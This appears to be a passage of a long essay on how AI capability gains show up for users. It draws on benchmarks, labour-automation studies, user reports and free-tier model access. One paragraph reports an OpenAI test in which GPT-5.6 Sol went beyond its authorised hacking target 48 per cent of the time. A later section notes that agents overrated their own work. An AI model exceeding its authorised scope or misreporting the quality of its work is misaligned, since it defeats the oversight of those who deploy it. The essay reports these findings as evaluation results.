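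*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives a formula for one common case. If an answer has k parts and a model gets each part right with probability s, the whole answer is right with probability sᵏ, as in the 50-step calculation. For a form with ten fields, raising accuracy per field from 80 to 95 per cent raises the share of perfect forms from 11 to 60 per cent.

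Scoring explains only part of these sudden jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks during training. Even on continuous measures, performance began to rise quickly only after the models' error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed in their random starting point. The results still formed separate clusters on a continuous measure.

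This research concerned the size and training of models, so it can't show how large the steps between commercial releases are. Schaeffer's argument also means something different for users than for researchers. A researcher can switch to a measure that gives partial credit, but someone who needs a working program can't do much with one that almost runs. For that person, the jump from failure to success is real even if the model's underlying ability rose smoothly.

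### How steep the curve is on software tasks

The curves METR fits to real results are less steep than the one in the first example, which makes the gap between the two users much smaller. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate but about 70 minutes at 80 per cent, which implies a slope of roughly 0.4. With that slope, when the horizon grows from one hour to four, success rises from 31 to 50 per cent on a four-hour task and from 81 to 90 per cent on a five-minute task.

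However, a slope of 0.4 is probably too low. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter everywhere. METR tested the effect by treating Opus 4.6 as having succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50 per cent horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, which implies a slope of about two thirds.

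A fitted curve also averages over many tasks, and the change on a single task can be much more abrupt. METR has made 34 tasks in its suite public. Opus 4.5 already succeeded every time on 28 of them, so nobody could have seen an improvement there. These are the success rates on the other six:

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
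| Finding a formula that fits data | 0% | 83% |
| Solving programming contest problems in Rust with a language model | 25% | 100% |
| A small study of scaling laws | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |
| A local research question | 0% | 0% |

A researcher whose work resembled the first task would have seen a complete change within about ten weeks, while one whose work resembled the last would have seen none. The example is extreme because METR was investigating why Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40 per cent, to about 7 hours, when METR left out the public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

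Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so a rise in a model's horizon from 4 to 15 minutes only slightly increased its chance of success on tasks of any length. Users in the GPT-4 period would therefore have noticed less improvement than METR's chart suggested.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

METR's tasks come mostly from software work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same pattern in a much wider range of jobs. In a "crashing wave", models quickly go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks. In a "rising tide", their success improves gradually on a broad range of tasks.

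The researchers started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model might save at least 10 per cent of the time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic cases of up to about 150 words that included all the necessary information. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each case in at most 700 words. The judges had at least six months' experience in the occupation and were not told that the answers came from AI. They estimated how long the task would take a person and rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would accept it without edits. The final data covered 6,648 tasks, 12,078 cases and 60,845 ratings, after the researchers discarded and replaced about 43 per cent of what they first collected.

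Overall, 60 per cent of the answers were good enough to use without edits, but only 27 per cent received a 9, meaning they were better than an average worker's. Two people with different standards could therefore form very different opinions of AI from the same answers.

Task length had little effect on success. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, a drop of 6.6 percentage points from the average rate of 60 per cent. In about half of the occupational groups, the researchers found no clear relationship between length and success.

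Frontier models' success rate on tasks lasting about 1.5 hours rose from roughly 60 per cent in spring 2024 to 70 per cent in summer 2025. Newer models improved on short and long tasks by similar amounts, 8 to 10 percentage points a year. If that pace continued, the best models would produce acceptable answers to most of these tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. The researchers regard this as an upper bound, because computing power may not keep growing as fast.

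Larger models had the greatest advantage over smaller ones on short tasks. This is the opposite of what Anthropic reported for Fable 5, whose lead over the company's other models grew as tasks became longer. The two results are hard to compare because Anthropic was describing a model that can work as an agent, while the models in this study only wrote a single answer.

On a steep curve, most of the benefit of a new model goes to people whose tasks are close to its horizon. They see a sudden improvement that other users don't. On the curve that Mertens and colleagues found, a fourfold increase in the horizon would raise success by only about 4 percentage points, whatever the length of the task, so everyone would benefit a little and hardly anyone would notice. Even the increase in success from 60 to 70 per cent, which took more than a year, would be hard to see without trying about 350 tasks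 with each model.

The study also shows that the horizon can grow rapidly without a large change for users. The length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's software tasks. Over 15 months, that length grew more than fortyfold, while success on any particular task rose by about ten percentage points. When the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, a slight upward shift moves the point where it crosses 50 per cent a long way. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. Predicting what users will notice requires the slope of the curve as well as the horizon.

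### Why the two studies disagree

When Mertens and colleagues re-analysed METR's original data, they found a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, four times as steep as the slope in their own data. They tested several possible explanations for the difference. METR's collection includes tasks that take only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones barely changed METR's slope. Workers may have misjudged how long the tasks in Mertens and colleagues' data take, making that curve look flatter than it is, but their estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Pooling strong and weak models did not explain it either, because the curves for individual models were also fairly flat.

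Inconsistent ratings are another possible explanation. If judges randomly accept some bad answers and reject some good ones, success rates on easy and hard tasks move closer together. But a simple calculation suggests that more than a third of the verdicts would have to be wrong to turn METR's slope into theirs.

The subject of the tasks does not explain much, since the slope among computing and mathematical occupations was 0.29, almost the same as in the whole study. What the models had to do is a more likely reason. In METR's tests, an agent uses tools over many steps, and a program usually decides whether the result passes. METR also excludes work that people could easily divide into independent parts, so solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Such tasks resemble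 the chain of 50 steps.

In the workplace study, by contrast, the model received all the facts in a short prompt and wrote one answer. A task might take a person ten hours because they have to collect information, talk to colleagues or open a lot of files, and the study's format removed that work. The researchers acknowledge they could not represent tasks that depend on using software or repeated exchanges with other people. The 700-word limit probably mattered less, since 84 per cent of the answers were under 600 words.

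Data from the use of Claude lies between the two. Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations in its chat app and a million requests through its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. All were from one week in November 2025, and most used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. On the API, the success rate fell from about 60 per cent for tasks under an hour to 45 per cent for those of five hours or more. It reached 50 per cent at 3.5 hours, compared with METR's horizon of 2 hours for the same model. In the chat app, the success rate fell so slowly that the fitted line would reach 50 per cent only at about 19 hours.

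Chat users can divide a long task into smaller ones and correct Claude's early mistakes before they ruin the rest of the work, which may explain the flatter line. This supervision could also hide an improvement, because a model that no longer needs the corrections will seem only somewhat better to someone who still checks each step.

People also choose which tasks to give the model, and they avoid those they expect it to fail. Anthropic warns that a better model might not show a higher success rate in such data, because users may give it harder work.

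### Whether the picture still holds for agents in 2026

The newest models in the workplace study date from August 2025, before Claude Opus 4.5 and all the 2026 releases, and the study didn't test any model as an agent. It is good evidence that written answers to workplace questions improved gradually until then, but it can't show whether an accountant who gave an agent a whole set of accounts in late 2026 would see gradual progress or a jump.

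Benchmarks from October 2026 suggest that agents still do much worse on longer tasks. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), the average share of goals that five models completed fell from 90 to 47 per cent as the workload grew about sixteenfold. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks in a simulated environment. Success rates were 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest ones of the same kind, with a 95 per cent interval of 29 to 58 points. Longer tasks also tended to involve more searching and stricter safety requirements, so length may not be the only cause.

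The drop also depends on the scaffold, the software around the model. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which one event must set off the next. On one group of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1's performance fell sharply at around five steps, but it declined more gradually when the model ran inside Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra held up best when it ran inside Codex. Two people using the same model in different scaffolds can therefore see it start to fail at different task lengths.

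## What a new release changes in practice

Users who report a sudden improvement usually describe a change in how they work. They leave an agent alone for longer, correct it less often or give it tasks they used to do themselves. These accounts contain details that benchmarks leave out, but the users know which model is new, and many change tools or projects at the same time. Tests that give old and new models the same work avoid that problem.

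### What users noticed

Andrej Karpathy dates the change in his own work to December 2025, according to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a write-up of an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia. Before then, he found coding agents "kind of helpful" but had to watch them for mistakes. Over the holiday break, he kept asking an agent for more and the results kept coming out fine, until he could not remember when he had last corrected it.

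The newest models at the time were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. By METR's measurements, the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 was ordinary, so an unusually large improvement isn't needed to explain Karpathy's experience. Mistakes may have become rare enough that checking every change was no longer worth his time. But a person who checks less also finds fewer mistakes, and Karpathy did find some when he looked. The code worked, but it was bloated and full of copied passages. In MenuGen, an app he built to illustrate restaurant menus, the agent had matched customers' payments to their logins by email address, which failed when a customer used different addresses for the two.

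Karpathy also complained that Opus 4.7, which he considered state of the art, could reorganise a codebase of 100,000 lines and still told him to walk to the car wash. In his April post, he had used the same mistake as an example of what people see when they judge AI by an old or free model. If a leading model makes it too, seeing the mistake is poor evidence that someone is using an outdated model.

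In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Jozefiak (2026) named three models in twelve months that made him stop and say "whoa". OpenAI and Anthropic released about a dozen major models in that period, so most of them did not get that reaction even from an enthusiast who runs his own agent.

The first of the three was Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, which Jozefiak used in Claude Code. With it, he went from "using AI" to building an agent that works while he sleeps and taking on projects he had written off as impossible. Shumer also credited Opus 4.6, along with GPT-5.3-Codex. The jump they perceived matches a large measured one, as METR's estimate of the time horizon more than doubled from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. However, Jozefiak credits the model and Claude Code together, and someone who tried Opus 4.6 in an ordinary chat window would have had only the model.

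With Claude Fable 5 in June, Jozefiak noticed the change in what he called the boring parts. The model knew more, found the right passage in a large amount of material, and seldom produced work he had to fix. He made it his default and had it direct smaller models, which did most of the work. People can notice such improvements in reliability only if they use a model often enough to know how frequently the old one went wrong.

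The third was GPT-6 Astra in September. Jozefiak thought it was a generation ahead at operating his computer, and he went back to paying for OpenAI's Codex even though his whole agent ran on Anthropic's models.

Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, had early access to Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens, the word fragments companies use to measure and bill AI use. At the standard price of $10 per million input tokens, 20 billion would cost $200,000, less any discount for text stored from earlier requests. One main agent often managed 20 to 50 others in parallel. Within a month, the writers had built a dozen tools for their own use, four of which replaced software they had been paying for. They had also trained a program to play a complicated board game and produced an audiobook of an old book. They compared Astra to a junior engineer who starts test runs, looks for problems,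 fixes them and runs everything again. Latent Space acknowledged that it wrote about Astra because OpenAI had offered the most generous trial limits, and it expected the same way of working to suit other frontier models of late 2026.

The company Every, which reviews AI products, had a more mixed experience. In *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, staff writer Katie Parrott says that Astra wrote the first draft of the company's review in one attempt, and that a colleague assumed she had written it. Astra also produced a training course close to the one another colleague wanted to teach. But it tended to add text and interface elements that nobody had requested, such as a breathing exercise in a design for a cosy island, and Claude Fable 5.1 still did better on complicated apps. Lee's software engineering scores also put Fable 5.1 slightly ahead of Astra.

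Experienced users also found little change in some cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommended Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but thought it was not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, was more impressed. From a single prompt, the model made a video that he rated at the level of a human expert. He still saw important gaps, but they were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or invented facts.

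Early testers criticised GPT-6.2 Astra for getting stuck in loops, but it came first on a benchmark of 206 specialist tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) still called it bad at software engineering, so a programmer and a lawyer could reasonably have reported opposite experiences of the release.

### The same work with an old and a new model

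METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) directly compares the first two models on Jozefiak's list, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. In this pilot study, researchers randomly assigned people to work with one of the two models. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which gave an existing AI model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

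This comparison held the tool and the task constant, and it supports Jozefiak's impression that Fable 5 was a substantial improvement. But it covers only one task, of a kind that AI companies care about. The participants also guided the models throughout, and an improvement in how long a model can work alone may appear smaller when a person is there to correct the weaker model.

OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra show how uneven a step can be. These are scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the older model:

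| Benchmark | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScore String Quartets | Reading printed music (maximum 1) | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific research tasks | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| BrowseComp | Finding information online | 90.4% | 91.5% |
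| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score | 60.9 | 61.2 |

The combined score hardly changed, while the success rate on scientific tasks nearly tripled. Someone who mainly asks the model to look things up online would have noticed almost no difference. On computer use, the feature that impressed Jozefiak, the score rose by only seven points, but the average time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40 in OpenAI's simulations, a change that is easy for users to notice but that success rates don't measure.

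OpenAI also tested whether the models stay within their instructions, which matters to anyone who lets an agent work unsupervised. It gave them a difficult or impossible hacking task and checked whether they went beyond the target they were allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. Both ran without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers.

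In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded it by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65 per cent. In February, AI had failed every task when an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job. Epoch expanded the set of tasks between the two tests, so comparing them gives only a rough indication of progress. When Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard for an employee.

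### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) covers more kinds of work over a longer period. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI developed it. It contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Each project has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include architecture, product design, video, audio, game development and data analysis. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project (average 28.9) and charged a median of $200 (average $633).

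The RLI excludes work that requires talking to a client or working in a team, and work that people can't easily inspect in a web browser, such as the server-side part of a website. Compared with most earlier tests of agents, it therefore contains much less of the programming that frequent users praise agents for.

An AI agent receives the brief and the files and has to deliver finished work. Three human evaluators compare the result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

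Evaluators agreed on 94.4 per cent of these verdicts, but this is weak evidence of reliability because almost all the work failed. Two people who each accepted 3 per cent of the projects at random would agree about as often. A second exercise provides better evidence. Evaluators compared two AI agents' work and either picked the better one or declared a tie. They agreed 57 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and chose opposite winners in only 6 per cent of cases.

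At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. GPT-5 reached 1.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8 per cent. About 46 per cent of the deliverables were of poor quality, 36 per cent were incomplete and 18 per cent included corrupted files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, such as sound effects for a retro video game, and in images, writing and charts made with code.

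Newer models still generally did better than older ones in the head-to-head comparisons. But a client would have rejected nearly everything any of them produced, so this progress had almost no practical value at the time.

### The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent

The number of projects in this table follows from the published rates:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Published by |
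|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | Anthropic |
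| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

GPT-5.2, one of the models available when Karpathy stopped correcting his coding agent, completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. Opus 4.6, which let Jozefiak's agent work overnight, completed 4.17 per cent. An architect or animator who tried the best models in February 2026 and found them useless for finished work would have been right. These results fit Karpathy's view that the early gains were concentrated in technical work better than Shumer's view that AI was improving at everything at once.

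The step from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is by far the largest, at 23 percentage points. Treating the projects as a random sample gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 15 to 31 points. By the same calculation, Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 could be from 2 to 13 points, and chance could easily explain the difference between Manus and Opus 4.6.

The first published rate for Fable 5 was slightly higher, at 16.1 per cent. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, explains that US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Anthropic suspended access to the model during this period and later restored it. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6 per cent, well above the other models tested by then.

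### How much of the gain came from the setup

The testing conditions changed along with the models. In the launch tests, GPT-5 completed 1.7 per cent of projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8 per cent when it operated a graphical desktop. The difference is only two projects, but it shows why the software a model works through matters when comparing rates. Opus 4.6 later ran in Claude Cowork, an agent product from Anthropic.

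The Center for AI Safety built a much more generous setup for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the setup in detail. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, each with a tool for controlling the screen and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. Agents had up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics chip when the work required one.

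The researchers also added a second agent as a critic. It opened the files, checked them against the brief as a demanding client would, and sent the work back for revision until it had no more objections or the budget ran out. This helped because the working agents tended to overrate their own work. The Center reports the improvement but gives no figure for it.

The doubling from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 therefore comes partly from better scaffolding, but nobody has published how much. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 make a fairer comparison because both had the new setup, though Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project and the other two models had up to $50. The Center set a higher limit for Fable 5 because the model costs more per token, and it chose the limits so that few projects would reach them.

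Fable 5.2's rate comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives no scaffold or budget beside the result and refers readers to a separate technical document for the methods. Fable 5.1's rate in the same table, 17.9 per cent, is close to the Center's result for Fable 5. This is some evidence that Anthropic's setup was not far more generous than the Center's, since such a setup should have helped Fable 5.1 too. Fable 5.2 also ran below its highest effort setting, so the comparison may understate its lead.

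With budgets this large, the rates are a limited guide to what an ordinary user would get. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professional. The real cost was lower because most projects finished within the limit, but a client would also have had to identify the one result in six that was good enough.

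When the Center grouped the RLI projects by how long they took professionals, it found that the models' success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, unlike on METR's software tasks. The models failed at some work that takes a skilled person little time, such as transcribing music or testing a game by playing it, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and code that would take a person hours. The flat curve in the workplace study by Mertens and colleagues could have resulted from testing only short written answers, but the RLI gives agents complete projects and still finds no decline. Across varied work, the kind of project therefore seems to matter more than its length, although a decline would be hard to detect with success rates this low.

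### A ring, an advertisement and a floor plan

The Center published the work of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on three projects, next to the professional's.

In the first, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval) instead of the rectangular emerald cut. The agent had to deliver a 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but on closer inspection, the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded, which a jeweller would not accept.

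The second project was a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The client supplied only a recorded voiceover. The newer models' animation looked better, moved more smoothly and followed the voiceover more closely.

The third required a floor plan with measurements, several furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom, all based on a scanned property plan and photographs. Newer models drew more accurate plans and more detailed 3D models, and Fable 5 did best. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the bathroom, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

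A client would have rejected all three of Fable 5's deliverables. The improvement is visible, but each deliverable still counts as a failure, so the improvement added nothing to the automation rate. Someone who judges AI by looking at such images could see a jump well before someone who needs finished work.

### The judge that overrated the newest models

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center also built an automated judge, a frontier model working as an agent. It opened the AI's work and the professional's in the appropriate programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted the judge's threshold until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models roughly matched the human rate of 3.3 per cent. They then tried it on two models it had not judged before.

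| Model | Human judges | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge still ranked the models almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. But it greatly overestimated the improvement. It scored both new models roughly 15 percentage points above the earlier ones, while people found gains of about 3 points for GPT-5.5 and 5 for Opus 4.8.

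The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the judge having the same weaknesses as the agents it was grading. To detect that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was fake, a judge has to open the 3D file, operate the software and inspect the shapes, and agents were still weak at this kind of computer use. The calibration probably made the problem worse. Older models often failed in obvious ways, with missing or corrupted files, and a threshold that catches those failures may not catch work that looks finished but is wrong.

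People who judge a new model from a quick look at its output are in a similar position. They would probably be right that it is better than the last one, but could be badly wrong about how much of its work is usable. This is a reason to trust reports such as "I no longer have to fix the code" more when the person has tested the code. It doesn't prove that enthusiastic users overestimate new releases, since many of them do inspect the output.

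### Skills that got worse

A new release can also be worse than its predecessor at some things. In OpenAI's results, Fable 5.1 scored 3.6 points above Fable 5 on a combined index but 2.5 points below it on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. A drop that small may be noise, but researchers have found much larger declines by breaking benchmarks down into separate skills.

*TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups a benchmark's questions by the skill they require. A language model suggests ways to group them, a program keeps the grouping that best separates the AI models' results, and the process repeats within each group. On DROP, a reading test with questions about names, places and numbers in a passage, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differed by only 0.7 points overall, but GPT-5.4 scored 41.2 points lower on questions that involve calculating with large numbers. It was also worse at basic arithmetic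 and at adding up sports results, and better at picking out people and places.

The exact size of the 41-point loss is uncertain. The method searches for groups of questions on which models differ, so it tends to find large gaps, and some groups may be small. In a group of 17 questions, for example, a difference of seven correct answers would be 41.2 points. The models also answered in a single turn, whereas an agent can run a short program to do the arithmetic. Still, someone who used the model to total figures in reports could have found GPT-5.4 worse than the earlier version, and the overall score would not have shown the decline.

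*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a decline that is harder to attribute to a small sample. It tests models on pictures whose subject can be recognised only by combining scattered cues. One type shows an animal drawn entirely in text characters. GPT-5.1 named the animal in about 143 of 321 such pictures, and GPT-5.5 in about 3. Across all twelve types of picture, the average score fell from 22.3 to 15.6 per cent. Human participants averaged 66 per cent.

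GPT-5.5 did slightly better than GPT-5.1 on ordinary photographs of animals, scoring 79.9 per cent against 78.6. Google's models also changed unevenly. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, recognition of partly covered text rose by 37 points but recognition of mirrored text fell by 33, so the older version was probably the better choice for the few people who need a chatbot to read mirrored text.

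## Which model an occasional user is judging

Testers choose their models by name, but most other people open an app and get whichever model the company has set for their account. Which model they get depends on whether they pay, which button they press, how much they have used the app that day, and whether they type or speak. If someone tried ChatGPT last week and concluded that AI had hardly changed, it is hard to interpret their opinion without knowing which model they tried.

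### Who pays

The share of ChatGPT users with a paid subscription changed little between January 2024 and July 2026, while the number of people with free accounts grew from about 100 million to about 850 million. According to press reports, 6 million of 110 million users paid in January 2024 (5.5 per cent), and 20 million of 500 million paid in April 2025 (4 per cent). Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimated the April 2025 share at about 5 per cent. By July 2026 the share was just under 6 per cent, based on figures from Axios.

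These figures are only a rough guide to who has a strong model. ChatGPT's cheap Go subscription uses the same model in ordinary chats as the free plan, but some people have a better model through work. In a US poll for Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), about 18 per cent of those who had used AI in the past week said their job gave them access to a chatbot, and another 18 per cent weren't sure.

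### Defaults, routing and usage limits

Reasoning models do much better on hard questions, but they are slower and cost more to run. For a time, ChatGPT used software called a router to automatically send complex or sensitive prompts to a "Thinking" model. OpenAI ended this for free and Go users on 11 December 2025 and made the quicker GPT-5.2 Instant their default, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Free Users to Cheaper Default AI Model*. OpenAI said the change was meant to give users more control.

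Most users had rarely used that control. Epoch AI wrote the same month that only a small fraction of users regularly turned on reasoning, and The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* noted that people had largely ignored the menu for switching models. Without the router, many free users probably got quick answers to questions that needed more reasoning.

In August 2026 OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family. They also got a "Think" button, which gives Luna more time on harder questions but doesn't switch to a stronger model. The Decoder concluded that free users had lost all access to OpenAI's best reasoning models, and that many wouldn't realise it because they assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT". OpenAI objected that Luna was better than the previous free default, GPT-5.5 Instant. Both points are correct. Even with the better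 default, free users couldn't try the model that subscribers were praising.

Usage limits can also change the model in the middle of a conversation. Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. Since May 2026, Google has based the Gemini app's limits on computing power instead of the number of messages. Google says complex prompts and long chats use up the allowance faster, so a free user who gives Gemini a demanding task will run out sooner than one who asks for recipes.

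Gemini's free service has changed the most. In November 2025, free users could send a limited number of prompts to Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model (Android Authority, *Gemini 3 Pro is so good*, 2025). From 9 October 2026, Google restricted them to Flash-Lite, a lightweight model (Mehta, *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans*, 2026). Five weeks later, Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and included free users, but they can't select it themselves. The app decides from each prompt whether to use it (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, 2026). Two free users who test Gemini on the same afternoon could therefore be judging different models.

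### ChatGPT's voice mode in April 2026

In April 2026, when Karpathy contrasted ChatGPT's voice mode with Codex, people who spoke to ChatGPT were using a much older model than people who typed. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* had described the difference some months earlier, when text chats ran on GPT-5.1 but voice used GPT-4o for subscribers and the smaller GPT-4o mini for free users. The upgrade was an interface change that moved voice into the ordinary chat window, so a subscriber could type one question to GPT-5.1, speak the next to GPT-4o, and see both answers in the same conversation. Willison thought the difference was easy to miss because people expect a talking AI to be the smartest one.

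Voice users were about two years of progress behind the frontier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released around the same time as GPT-4o, scores 130 on Epoch's capability index, and the frontier trend had reached almost 160 by April 2026. If GPT-4o was about as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, voice users were some 30 points behind, and the frontier gains 14 points a year. The old model doesn't explain every mistake in the viral videos, though, since Opus 4.7 also failed the car-wash question.

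On 8 July, OpenAI replaced the old voice model, which listened, reasoned and spoke by itself, one turn at a time. Its successor, GPT-Live, can listen and speak at once. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* explains that when a question needs more thought, GPT-Live passes it to a reasoning model and keeps talking until the answer is ready. The reasoning model was GPT-5.5 at launch. Since September it has been GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, depending on the user's plan, according to OpenAI's release notes. Free users talk to a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini. Thurrott reported that conversations with video or screen sharing still used the older kind of voice model at launch.

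The voice mode is therefore no longer a good example of an outdated model. But someone who gave up on it in April wouldn't know that unless they tried it again.

### Are free versions "over a year behind"?

In February 2026, ChatGPT's free default, GPT-5.2 Instant, was two months old, and free Gemini users had some access to Gemini 3 Pro, which was about three months old. By release date, then, Shumer was wrong to write that month that the free version of AI was "over a year behind" the paid one. On 17 February, six days after Fortune printed Shumer's essay, Anthropic also gave free users the new Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Launches Claude Sonnet 4.6 as Default Model* (2026).

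Shumer was more accurate about how people used the free versions. The voice mode was about two years behind. Reasoning models had been public since September 2024, so a free user who got only instant answers was missing a 17-month-old advance.

By late 2026 the lag in release dates was between a few weeks and a few months:

| Service | Free model | Newest model for subscribers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
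| ChatGPT | GPT-6 Luna (22 September) | GPT-6.2 (17 November) | 8 weeks |
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 5 (30 June) | Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) | 19 weeks |
| Gemini | Gemini 4 Hydrogen (12 November) | Gemini 4 Neon (by 30 November) | under 3 weeks |

GPT-6 Luna appeared first in OpenAI's agent products and began reaching free users' chats on 8 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). At the end of that month, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still listed the older GPT-5.6 Luna, so even a user who looked up their model could have got the wrong answer. GPT-6.2 reached subscribers' chats on 23 November, and OpenAI gave no date for free users, according to Schock's *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) reported Sonnet 5 as the new default in June, and the Claude row is based on the assumption that it still is. The date for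 Neon is the latest possible one, based on the plans listed in Google's *Get more out of Gemini* at the end of November.

For comparison, developers who pay by the token switch to new models quickly. Epoch AI found that on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, nearly all use of Anthropic's models moved to the latest one within two months.

How far free users are behind is better measured by how long ago the best public model was about as good as the free model is now than by release dates, because companies often release a small model alongside a large one, or soon after. In a statement quoted by 9to5Mac, Anthropic described the performance of Sonnet 5, Claude's free model, as close to that of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, so free users were about five and a half months behind when Fable 5.2 arrived in November.

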